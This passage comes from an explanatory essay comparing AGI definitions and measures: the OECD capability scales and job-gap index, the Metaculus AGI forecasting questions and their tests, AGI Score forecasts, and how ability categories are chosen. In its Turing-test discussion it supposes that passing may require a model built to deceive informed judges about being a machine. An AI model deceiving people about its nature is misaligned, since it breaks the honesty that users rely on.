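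| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 | 71.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 | 63.1 |

GPT-5.4 ranks second of the four models on average but last on the largest rotas, where Claude Opus 4.6 ranks second. The ranking therefore depends on how much weight the large problems get, even within a single task that tests one ability, planning.

The scores also can't go into a cognitive profile as they stand, because they compare the models with perfect software rather than people. Few adults could fill 3,360 slots well by hand, so a score of 31 might beat nearly the whole human sample. But a patient person with a spreadsheet might do better, and a human trial would be needed to find out.

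As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a profile of a real model across all ten faculties. Other researchers have used the list more narrowly. *Gubernaut* (2026), for example, presents a software controller for a language model and uses the ten faculties to identify which abilities the controller might affect. Its designers attribute generation, reasoning and problem solving to the underlying model, and they leave learning out of scope. They compare the system with and without the controller, which shows the controller's effect but not how the system compares with people.

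## The OECD's nine capability scales

In June 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*, which lists abilities and rates existing AI systems on them. Experts rated the systems by comparing them with written descriptions, so they did not need the large human trial that DeepMind's framework, published nine months later, requires. The publication is for policy makers who want to follow AI progress without interpreting test results themselves. The OECD calls it a beta version and has invited corrections.

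The indicators are nine scales: language; vision; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; manipulation; and robotic intelligence. The last two concern robots. Manipulation means handling objects, and robotic intelligence means moving around and carrying out tasks independently. The OECD's companion technical report also contains a draft scale for consciousness, which the beta version leaves out.

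### The five levels

Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers things AI has long been able to do, such as finding web pages by keyword. Level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the levels differ in kind, so a system usually moves up by doing something new, and a higher score on the same test may not be enough.

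The human standard for level 5 varies between scales. In vision, a level 5 system sees as well as people do. In manipulation, it matches a skilled person working under strict time limits. In creativity, it matches world-class creators, and one example task is writing an autobiography that becomes an international bestseller. The general population's creativity is at level 4. In language, a level 5 system can learn any language "on the fly from small datasets", which most people can't do. The OECD acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, and it plans either to make the comparisons consistent or to vary them deliberately.

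### Knowledge, learning and memory, level by level

Christian Lebiere, who wrote this scale for the OECD, based it on models of how people acquire, store and use knowledge.

| Level | What the system does | Typical tasks | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stores and retrieves structured information exactly, using tables, rules and logical queries | Accounting, statistics, managing schedules | Databases |
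| 2 | Searches "loosely organised information" by linking search terms statistically to results | Online shopping, news gathering, travel planning | Search engines |
| 3 | Learns what information means and generalises to new situations, but can't learn in real time | Writing stories, summarising, programming | Large language models |
| 4 | Learns "incrementally through interaction with the world" and notices gaps in its knowledge | Housework, supporting elderly people | Experimental agents in limited settings |
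| 5 | Combines different kinds of knowledge, learning and memory with human-like flexibility, and overcomes problems such as invented facts | Scientific research, public policy decisions, arguing legal cases | None yet |

From bottom to top, the table roughly lists the main developments in AI so far and then the main ones still to come, as the OECD intended for each scale. The levels describe what a system can do and, in part, how it works. Lebiere placed systems on the scale by analysing their designs to see what kinds of information they could store, retrieve and learn. Morris and colleagues deliberately avoided this in Levels of AGI, which classifies systems only by their performance.

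The order in which AI gained its abilities also isn't quite a ranking of how capable systems are. A language model is at level 3, but a database at level 1 is much more reliable for keeping accounts. The forecast order of future abilities may also turn out to be wrong. A system that only handles text could become useful for scientific research, a level 5 task, before any robot can do the housework at level 4, and the scale has no obvious place for such a system.

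The scale also rates language models much higher than the AGI Score does. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero out of ten for storing new memories. A model with the same weakness is in the middle of the OECD's scale, which doesn't require learning from experience until level 4.

### How the experts made the scales

The OECD based its scales on a small number of broad abilities from human psychology, aiming to cover all the abilities people use at work. Economists often study automation by dividing jobs into tasks, but the OECD decided against this because the modern economy has thousands of tasks, and most draw on several skills at once.

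A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales over five years. Another 25 researchers reviewed the results in late 2024. Some judged whether the framework was comprehensive, and others each reviewed a scale in their own field.

Ideally, people and AI systems would have taken the same tests at every level. Few such tests existed, so the experts used what evidence they could find and filled the gaps with their own judgement. The amount of evidence varied a great deal:

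- For language, the authors sampled half of the roughly 40 types of task that researchers use to organise the field, such as translation and answering questions.
- For manipulation, the author found 11 benchmark tasks, none of which covered levels 4 and 5 comprehensively.
- For creativity, there was no comprehensive benchmark, so the authors adapted two theories of human creativity and looked for AI systems that illustrated each level.
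- For robotic intelligence, the authors combined published research with workshops and interviews to find a consensus.

The vision team did the most systematic work. It rated 120 applications from a database of more than 600, and placed half at level 2, three at level 4 and none at level 5. It also used the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT to rate 32 component abilities, such as detecting motion. ChatGPT's answers are weak evidence about the state of computer vision, but the two sets of ratings were similar.

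### The ratings of November 2024

The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* contains the ratings, which describe the most advanced systems of November 2024.

| Scale | Level | Systems at that level | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | GPT-4o | Robust reasoning, freedom from invented facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO | A body and identity (GPT-4o); good problem solving (AIBO) |
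| Problem solving | 2 | Logic-based planning programs | Reliable handling of problems described in everyday language |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program | Ability to judge its own work and adapt it to a context |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Leading language models | Ability to evaluate their own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models | Learning from interaction with the world |
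| Vision | 3 | Vision systems in advanced self-driving vehicles | Learning from their own mistakes |
| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms | Ability to cope with clutter and change |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation | Reliable multi-step work and collaboration |

Each row gives the best that any kind of AI could do, so the ratings don't describe a single system. The language rating comes from a chatbot, and the creativity rating from a program that plays board games. The OECD's experts considered language models typically level 2 in creativity. In problem solving, they thought language models could handle everyday descriptions, a level 3 ability, but were closer to level 1 in the kinds of problem they could solve. A profile of GPT-4o alone would therefore have been lower than the published one, and would have included two robotics scales on which GPT-4o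 could do little or nothing.

Every rating is 2 or 3 because the experts put what AI had already achieved in the lower levels and what remained in the upper ones, which placed the state of the art near the middle. A 3 in both vision and language therefore doesn't show that AI is equally close to human ability in the two.

A system receives a level if it has "most aspects" of it, so ratings near the boundaries are open to argument. The experts placed language models on the border between levels 2 and 3 in language and rounded up to 3. The OECD's chapter on methods is stricter. It requires AI to reliably reproduce every aspect of an ability up to the level it receives, although different systems may supply different aspects. Language models in 2024 invented facts and reasoned weakly, so level 3 would have been hard to justify under that rule.

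The ratings are almost two years old and predate the wave of AI agents released in 2025, which the OECD promised to consider in its next edition. It planned a first update for early 2026, but no new ratings seem to have appeared. In June 2026, the newest publication on the page for the OECD's Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills project was a study that applies the scales to jobs.

### Level 5 on every scale as a definition of AGI

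The OECD calls level 5 on every scale "a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence", but it sets no threshold for AGI and doesn't combine the nine ratings into a total. If governments adopted that benchmark, they would have an enumerated definition that requires a pass in every category. They would also have to decide whether one system must reach level 5 on all nine scales or whether different systems could count toward different scales, as they do in the published ratings.

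A text model could not qualify, however well it reasoned. Typical level 5 tasks in manipulation include helping a person get dressed and carrying out search and rescue. Yet the OECD describes AGI as AI that matches people's cognitive and social abilities, which seems to leave out physical skill. Whether physical abilities belong on such a list is disputed, but dropping the two robotics scales would not let a text model qualify. It would still fail at vision, and the social interaction scale includes having a body, because the authors think full human social life depends on one.

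Hardly any people would qualify either. Someone with ordinary eyesight and creativity would be at level 5 in vision but level 4 in creativity. Level 5 in problem solving requires solving complex problems across fields such as science, law, education and medicine, and very few people have trained in all of them. The benchmark is closer to the combined abilities of several gifted specialists than to those of a typical adult. It might be useful for identifying an extremely capable machine, but failing it would be poor evidence that a system is less general than a person.

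Like a full AGI Score, the benchmark would be a poor warning of danger, because a system could cause serious harm without being able to do level 4 manipulation tasks such as unloading a dishwasher.

### From the scales to jobs and schools

The OECD designed the scales partly to study work. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* describes the method, which is to decide what level of each ability a job requires and then subtract AI's current level. The job descriptions come from O*NET, an American database of about 900 occupations.

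The OECD illustrates this with a teacher who adapts lessons to pupils with different needs. It tentatively puts the task at level 5 in language, because the teacher has to explain things clearly to pupils from different backgrounds. The task also requires level 5 in social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. On the 2024 ratings, AI is two levels short in language, three in social interaction and two in problem solving.

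Full automation of a task may be technically possible if AI has every ability the task needs, while people and AI might divide the work if it has only some of them. The OECD wants people in each occupation to discuss these results and whether society wants AI to do the task at all.

The scales are relevant to both how schools teach and what they teach. If AI could reliably give instruction and feedback, teachers might spend more time motivating pupils and dealing with difficult relationships. If AI can do much of what pupils are being prepared to do as adults, schools may need to change the curriculum. The OECD leaves those decisions to education authorities because such decisions depend on values as well as on what is technically possible.

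In May 2026 the OECD applied the method to whole occupations in *The OECD AI exposure measure*. Its AI Capability Gap index is low where AI comes close to what a job requires. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but LPL’s chief economist sees potential upside* (2026) gives the figures for several groups of occupations:

| Occupations | Overall gap |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
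| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Some jobs, such as data entry, have a gap of about zero. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* explains that this doesn't mean those jobs will disappear, because employers also have to consider costs, regulation and how the work is organised.

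### Why the levels can't properly be averaged

The scales run from 1 to 5, so a gap on one scale can't be more than four levels. An overall gap of 6.4 therefore can't be an average. The index appears to add up the gaps across scales, which treats every step as the same size.

The OECD's levels are ordinal, meaning that they rank systems without measuring the distance between them. Similarly, places in a race don't show how far apart the runners finished. The runner-up may have been one second behind the winner and a minute ahead of the runner in third.

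Suppose one job needs level 5 in language, where AI is at level 3, and another needs level 3 in both problem solving and social interaction, where AI is at level 2. Both jobs have a total gap of two, but nobody has shown that the two gaps are equally difficult to close. The first requires AI that keeps learning throughout its life and picks up new languages from very little data, while the second requires AI that can handle everyday descriptions of problems and interpret body language.

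Averages have the same problem. Imagine that system C is at level 3 on two scales, while system D is at level 2 on one and level 4 on the other. Both average 3. The result changes if the levels have difficulty values that keep the same order but have uneven steps:

| Difficulty of levels 2, 3 and 4 | System C's average | System D's average |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 (equal steps) | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 6 (harder step from 3 to 4) | 3 | 4 |
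| 2, 5, 6 (harder step from 2 to 3) | 5 | 4 |

The OECD's descriptions don't favour any of these rows, so they can't settle whether C or D is more advanced overall.

A percentage would be even more misleading. The nine ratings for 2024 add up to 22 out of a possible 45, or 49%. Because every scale starts at 1, the lowest possible total is 9, and measured from there AI had advanced 13 of 36 steps, or 36%. Neither percentage measures how much work remains to reach level 5 on every scale.

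Levels with the same number may not match across scales either. The OECD notes that its experts disagreed about when AI would stop inventing facts. Critical evaluation of knowledge appears at level 3 in metacognition, but the solution to invented facts appears at level 5 in the scale for knowledge, learning and memory. Even the order within a scale is sometimes doubtful. In metacognition, the level 3 example is a robot working out how to use an unfamiliar door handle, and the level 5 example is an assistant finding a file on a computer and emailing it to someone. Software could plausibly do the level 5 task before a robot could open the door.

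Researchers often average ordinal ratings anyway, and this does little harm when the conclusion stays the same under different step sizes. The contrast between office support at 0.8 and community and social service at 6.4 would probably remain, but the difference between 6.4 and 5.8 might not. The OECD could check by recalculating the index with several sets of uneven steps. It could also report how many scales AI falls short on for each job, which requires no assumption about step size but counts a narrow miss the same as a wide one.

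## Lists of tests in forecasting questions about AGI

The OECD can leave the boundaries between its levels open to argument because nobody using its ratings has to name the day AI reached level 3, but a forecasting question needs a date. On Metaculus, a website where people predict events and build a record of their accuracy, two questions about general AI have been open since 2020. Each lists four tests with pass marks, and people often quote the median forecasts as estimates of when AGI will arrive.

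### Four tests for "weakly general AI"

Anthony (2020), a Metaculus user, opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* in January 2020. An early version was titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, although it described its tests as "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than a related question about AI matching people.

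| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a program that judges can't tell from a person in written conversation |
| Winograd schemas | At least 90% on a robust version of the test, such as Winogrande, on which people score 90% or more |
| SAT mathematics | The 75th percentile of that year's students (a score of 600 in 2016) on the full mathematics section of an exam from about 2015 to 2020, using only images of the pages |
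| Montezuma's Revenge | Learn this Atari game from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that common sense resolves. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a reader knows that "it" means the trophy.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground pyramid full of traps. The game is hard for systems that learn by trial and error because a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. The 100-hour limit makes it harder still, since that is about 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second, and researchers commonly train systems on 200 million frames of an Atari game. The game is the only one of the four tests that limits how much a system can practice, so it comes closest to Chollet's idea of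 intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

The early version also required the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Metaculus has since dropped this limit, which was sensible. A developer who trains a model on much of the internet would struggle to show how many old exams the data contained, so a capable system might never have qualified.

The standard of comparison is "a typical college-educated human", who should find all four tests easy. The SAT pass mark does not fit this description well, since about three-quarters of the students who take the exam score below it.

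### Four harder tests for a "general AI system"

Metaculus' more demanding question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), opened that August. The prediction-market site Manifold has a question of the same name that copies the Metaculus criteria.

| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a two-hour conversation with text, images and audio files, in which judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine |
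| Robotics | With suitable hardware and written instructions, satisfactorily assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or an equivalent |
| Knowledge | An average of at least 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and at least 75% in every subject |
| Programming | At least 90% on the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of coding problems, counting only the first program the system writes for each |

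One demonstration is enough for the model car test, and for the Turing test if Metaculus considers it well designed. Dan Hendrycks led the team that made MMLU, helped make APPS, and later led the work on the AGI Score.

The 75% minimum may no longer apply. The Metaculus text of March 2026, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, omits it and requires only the 90% average. An average lets high scores in some subjects make up for a low score in another. A system that scored 95% in 56 subjects and 25% in the other, by guessing at random, would average almost 94%, so it would pass the newer version but fail the older one. However, with a minimum in every subject, a system that always answered correctly would fail if more than a quarter of the listed answers in one subject were wrong.

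This question has a much looser comparison group than the first, since it requires only that "at least some humans" can complete each test. Very few people could pass all four, because someone who can build the car and hold a conversation will rarely also score 90% across subjects that include law, medicine and physics.

### One system, and three ways to resolve the question

Both questions require a single "unified" system to pass every test. For example, the system should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, or report its progress and identify objects while it builds the car. This requirement is meant to exclude a collection of specialised programs, the "big switch statement" that worried participants in the Knoxville workshop. It is less clear whether a system counts as unified if a language model hands the assembly to separate robot-control software and describes the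 work from that software's reports. Such a system could explain what it was doing, but the ability to build the car would belong mainly to the robot-control software.

The general question can resolve, meaning that Metaculus settles the answer, in three ways:

- someone demonstrates a system that passes all four tests;
- the developers make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system could pass them;
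- a committee of the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decides by majority vote.

The early text of the weaker question includes the first two and calls for a vote only in disputed cases. Under both sets of rules, the answer is the date when the public could first read or hear about the system and its capabilities, even if the decision comes much later.

The second and third routes allow a question to resolve even if nobody has run the model car test. But they also weaken the main advantage of exact tests, because a developer has a commercial interest in announcing a general AI system, and three people could disagree about whether one exists as easily as anyone else.

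### The arithmetic of passing every test

When a system has to pass every test, the date depends on the test it passes last. If each of four tests has an 80% chance of being passed by a given year, the chance that all four will be passed by then depends on how the tests are related.

| Relation between the four tests | Chance of passing all four |
|---|---|
| Perfectly correlated, so a world in which one is passed is a world in which all are | 80% |
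| Partly correlated: 80% for one, then 90%, 95% and 95% for each of the others, given the passes before it | about 65% |
| Independent | about 41% |
| At most one is ever failed, but it could be any of them | 20% |

If the four tests are independent, the chance of passing all of them is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. In the last row, a system never fails more than one test, so the four 20% chances of failure add up to 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of passing all four.

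The true figure for the general question is probably between the one that assumes independence and the one that assumes perfect correlation. Better language models should help with both the exam questions and the programming, so these two are closely related. Assembling a model car also requires good robot hands and the ability to handle small parts, which may improve at a different pace.

By the same arithmetic, a forecast for the whole list can be much later than the forecasts for its parts. If four independent tests each have a 50% chance of being passed by a certain year, the chance of passing all four by then is about 6%. For an even chance of passing all four, each would need a chance of about 84%, because 0.84⁴ is roughly 0.5.

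Metaculus has a separate forecast for a test similar to one on the list. In mid-October 2025, the median forecast in *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029. Two weeks later, the median for the general AI system was June 2033. The four-year gap can't all be due to the other tests, since only 175 people had forecast the Turing test, compared with about 1,800 for the full list. But it is what one would expect if forecasters thought another test, such as robotics, would take longer.

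If AI systems are much further from passing one test than the others, the other tests hardly affect the forecast. For example, if three tests are certain to be passed and the fourth has a 30% chance, the chance of passing all four is 30%. A forecast that people quote as the date of AGI may therefore be mostly a forecast of when a system will pass the model car test.

### Tests that keep a question open

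Passing a test also requires somebody to run it. Suppose a system could already pass the last test, but there is only a 30% chance each year that anyone will run it. The chance that nobody has run it after three years is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Such a delay can easily happen when people lose interest in a test. The Loebner competition hasn't taken place since 2019, so somebody would have to organise a comparable event.

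In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four tests for weakly general AI as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. Since these are different models, his count doesn't by itself show that one system has passed all three tests, though this matters little if later models have kept the abilities of earlier ones.

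The Turing test is a more serious point of disagreement. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the LessWrong forum, describes it as the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which someone actively tries to make the system fail. Metaculus administrators have also interpreted the Loebner standard as requiring reasonably well-informed judges, so fooling people who know little about chatbots would not be enough to pass.

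Informed judges can easily identify a commercial model by asking for something it refuses to do and most people would do without hesitation, such as swearing at the judge. A model that could imitate a person very well could still fail because its developer trained it to be polite or to disclose that it is an AI. Passing may require a developer to build a version designed to deceive, which most developers have little reason to do.

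The Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, has attracted the most complaints. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about an OpenAI agent that uses a computer, describes the game as the requirement that has kept the question open. The post argues that the question has been resolved in spirit since 2020, the year of GPT-3 and Agent57, a DeepMind system that learned to play Atari games, including this one. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* also bet against an early date because of the game and the need for a unified system.

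Montezuma's Revenge is still a useful test. Agent57 needed far more than 100 hours of play and could not hold a conversation or take an exam. The game is also meant to test whether a system can learn an unfamiliar skill quickly, an important part of general intelligence that none of the other three tests requires. However, the game is old and famous, so it is no longer unfamiliar. A language model has probably read several guides to its 24 rooms, and the criteria don't specify whether that reading counts towards the 100 hours. A new game of similar difficulty would be a fairer test.

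For the general question, the model car is the clearest remaining obstacle. Language models have improved quickly at controlling robots. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked its models to operate a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do any of the tasks alone, and people working with a model took 181 minutes to finish them. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 completed all but one without help in under ten minutes. However, directing a walking robot is very different from assembling a model car from small parts, and the task Opus 4.7 failed involved moving a ball into position.

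People have criticised the general question both as too demanding and as not demanding enough. A system that could do all office work but couldn't control a robot would transform the economy and still fail. But Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the possibility that a rigid system, unable to develop new abilities for itself, could pass. Its traders put the chance that the list is too weak at 76%, though only seven people traded. Both criticisms seem right, because the list requires robotics, which many definitions of AGI leave out, but doesn't require a system to remember anything for longer than a two-hour conversation.

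### How the forecasts have moved

In 2020, the median forecast for the general AI system was about 50 years away. By December 2024, it was 2031. The table shows later forecasts, with the range covering the middle half of each forecast in brackets where available. Each forecast gives a 25% chance of a date before this range and a 25% chance of a date after it.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
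|---|---|---|
| 9 August 2025 | – | July 2032 (November 2027 to December 2041) |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026 to June 2030) | – |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

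Between the end of August 2025 and June 2026, a period of less than ten months, the Metaculus median date for weakly general AI moved 14 months later. The forecasts then moved sharply earlier. The latest medians are about nine months earlier than the June Metaculus median for the weaker question and more than two years earlier for the general one.

These movements don't show how much progress AI made, because the median can also change when new people join in or forecasters change their minds about what the tests require. On the weaker question, a forecaster may believe that the abilities already exist and still predict a late date because nobody seems interested in the Atari game. When Manifold's "weak AGI" market opened, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025, and that day passed without the question resolving.

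The lower end of the latest range for weakly general AI, 23 September 2026, has also passed, but that isn't necessarily a mistake. The answer is the date when a qualifying system was first publicly described, so Metaculus could still decide later that a system announced before then met the criteria. Neither question appears to have resolved by early October 2026.

### Forecasts of the AGI Score

The AGI Score is a different kind of target for forecasters because it is a total that can rise gradually. The most detailed forecast is in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. His estimates imply that if there is no such release by the end of 2028, there is a 60% chance of one in the following two years.

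Khoja and Hiscott base the forecast on their judgement of how hard each remaining gap is to close. They distinguish ordinary research and engineering, breakthroughs about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024, and changes as large as the transformer, the design behind modern language models. They think ordinary work will be enough for everything except long-term memory storage, which needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models.

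The evidence for ordinary progress is strongest on tests that two generations of model have taken. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, while people average 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests memory for the layout of a space, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%. Leading models also score 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when they receive the puzzles as text instead of pictures. This suggests that GPT-5 lost points on induction more because it had trouble seeing the patterns than because it had trouble reasoning about them.

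For some other abilities, Khoja and Hiscott rely more on optimism. On IntPhys 2, which asks whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott expect general improvements to help, but they have no rising trend to support this. For memory storage, they cite the attention AI companies are giving the problem, which shows that the companies think it matters but not that they are close to solving it.

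A threshold of 95% leaves little room for strong scores to make up for weak ones. A model with no points for memory storage can score at most 90%, so it can't reach the threshold without the breakthrough. But a model could miss all four points for avoiding invented facts and still reach 96% if everything else were perfect. The forecast is therefore much like one for a list of compulsory tests. Khoja and Hiscott name five remaining problems: continual learning, visual reasoning, understanding of the physical world, invented facts and spatial memory. If all five had to be solved and they were independent, each would need about an 87% chance of being solved by the end of 2028 for the overall chance to be 50%.

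The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that rate it would reach 95% at a similar date, around September 2028. But this extrapolation uses only two data points, and part of the rise came from adding vision and hearing, which can't be repeated. The past rate is also little help in predicting when the memory storage score will rise above zero.

By July 2026, Khoja had added a note to a repost of his and Hiscott's article, saying that the latest models made him more confident in the forecast. He kept the same probabilities, including 50% for a high score by 2028, so he may mean that progress was matching his expectations rather than that a high score had become more likely.

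In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues called a score of 100% within a year unlikely. This was a safe prediction because GPT-5 was 43 points short. The year is nearly over, and nobody appears to have published such a score for any model. Some indirect evidence also suggests that learning from experience remains difficult. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play the card game Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times. It encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes, but their scores did not improve.

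No public forecasting question about the AGI Score seems to exist. Writing one would be difficult because the total depends partly on the grader, and a disagreement over one or two points could change the answer if the threshold is 95%. The question would have to name the version of the definition and the graders, and somebody would have to pay the graders to test each new model.

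## How the categories are chosen and whether human categories fit machines

Metaculus requires a general AI system to assemble a model car but not to remember anything for longer than a conversation. The AGI Score includes long-term memory but leaves out almost all physical skill. A machine could come close to one standard and fall far short of the other because the two cover different categories, whatever the thresholds and weights.

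The table compares how seven lists treat six abilities. The last list comes from *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a framework for judging whether a model works like a human mind, not a definition of AGI. Part of the framework scores how general the model is, using categories from CHC theory, the classification of human abilities that the AGI Score is based on.

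| List | Speed | Metacognition | Social cognition | Attention | Learning | Physical skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knoxville workshop | No | Partly, as modelling oneself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Levels of AGI | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AGI Score | Yes | No | Within other domains | Within other domains | As memory storage | Only moving a pointer |
| OECD scales | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, two scales |
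| DeepMind's faculties | Measured separately | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, within generation |
| Metaculus, general AI | No | No | Only through conversation | No | No | Yes |
| LAPITHS generality score | Measured separately | No | No | No | No | Yes |

"No" means only that the list has no category for the ability. A system that can't pay attention will still do badly on most of the OECD's scales, although none of them is about attention. But an ability counts for more when it has its own category. In the AGI Score, speed has one and is worth ten points, while theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and believe, doesn't and is worth two.

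Two lists can also include the same ability and disagree about what a good result is. The AGI Score gives points for being at least as fast as an educated adult. Da Pelo and colleagues give the highest mark for taking exactly as long as a person:

time score = 1 ÷ (1 + |model's time − human time| ÷ human time)

A model that takes a tenth of the human time scores 0.53, hardly better than the 0.5 for a model that takes twice the human time. This scoring makes sense for testing whether a model works like a person, but it would be an odd way to measure its capability.

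### Three ways of finding categories

The AGI Score and LAPITHS take most of their categories from correlations among human test scores. This method works only for abilities on which people differ. If every adult gets full marks on a test, the scores can't correlate with anything, so factor analysis can't detect the ability behind them. Almost every adult knows what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete, and can say what they did this morning. These abilities matter a great deal, but they do little to help psychologists compare people's intelligence. A list based only on correlations could therefore omit abilities that people share but a machine may lack. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid some of this problem by testing common sense as part of general knowledge.

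DeepMind took its faculties mainly from theories of mental processes. This method doesn't depend on differences between healthy people, so it can identify processes that everyone uses, such as attention. It gives less prominence to what people have learned. Knowledge, literacy and mathematics make up 30 of the 100 points in the AGI Score, but DeepMind has no separate faculty for any of them and covers them within broader ones such as memory and problem solving. Theories of mental processes also don't determine how many categories there should be.

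The Knoxville workshop and the OECD relied on agreement among experts. Experts can include abilities that matter in practice even if no psychological theory covers them. However, the result depends on whom the organisers invite, and participants can easily overlook an ability that none of them studies. The OECD has scales for language, vision and robotics, all established branches of AI research, but none for attention, which is mainly a topic in psychology.

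### The dispute over physical skill

Physical skill divides the lists more sharply than any other ability in the table. LAPITHS gives it more weight than any of the others do. Da Pelo and colleagues use four cognitive domains: quantitative knowledge, fluid reasoning, visual processing, and language. They combine several other CHC categories, including smell, touch and body movement, into a fifth domain for sensory and motor abilities. A model receives 0, 0.5 or 1 in each domain, and the fifth makes up half of the total:

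generality = 0.5 × (average of the four cognitive domains) + 0.5 × (sensory and motor abilities)

One system scored this way is Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that its developers trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur works only with text, and it gets 1 for quantitative knowledge, reasoning and language, and 0 for vision and for sensory and motor abilities. Its total depends heavily on how much physical skill counts.

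| Treatment of sensory and motor abilities | Centaur's generality |
|---|---|
| Half of the total, as in LAPITHS | 0.375 |
| One of five equal domains | 0.60 |
| Left out | 0.75 |

Under the LAPITHS formula, a flawless reasoner with perfect vision but no other senses and no body would score 0.5. So would a robot with perfect senses and movement but no ability to reason, calculate, use language or interpret what it saw.

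Da Pelo and colleagues justify the weight with evidence that the body is central to human cognition. They could add that CHC theory has categories for touch and movement, so anyone who claims to follow the theory needs a reason to drop them. Hendrycks and colleagues' reason is that they are measuring the mind. This is a persuasive reason not to count missing body parts against a machine, since nobody concludes that a person's intelligence has become less general when an accident takes away their ability to move.

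The argument is less persuasive for the control of movement. Tying a knot or catching a ball takes hands, but it also requires predicting how objects will move and correcting errors within a fraction of a second, which seems at least partly mental. A tester could measure the skill without requiring the hardware by giving the system a simulated body, much as the AGI Score already lets a system use a virtual mouse.

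Whether a definition should require even that depends on its purpose. Physical skill is essential for predicting when machines could do every job, but much less important for deciding whether a machine can think about as many things as a person can. LAPITHS is meant for judging whether a model can help explain human thought, which develops in a body, so its formula is not evidence that AGI needs a body.

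### The argument for human categories

Most of these lists start from human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues do so because they regard humans as "the only existing example of general intelligence". Their argument rests on three premises:

1. Humans are the only known general intelligence.
2. Human abilities divide into categories that psychologists have identified.
3. A machine that lacks one of these abilities is not general.

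If all three are true, testers should check a machine against every human category.

Whether humans are the only example of general intelligence depends on what the term means. Psychologists use it for a pattern of correlated abilities, which researchers have also found in dogs, orangutans and deer, as Ilić and Gignac (2023) note in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. Definitions of AGI are about breadth of ability, and humans do seem to be the only example of that, since no other animal has anything like human breadth. But a single example can't show which of its features are essential. Someone who had only seen birds fly might include feathers in the definition of flight, which would wrongly exclude aeroplanes.

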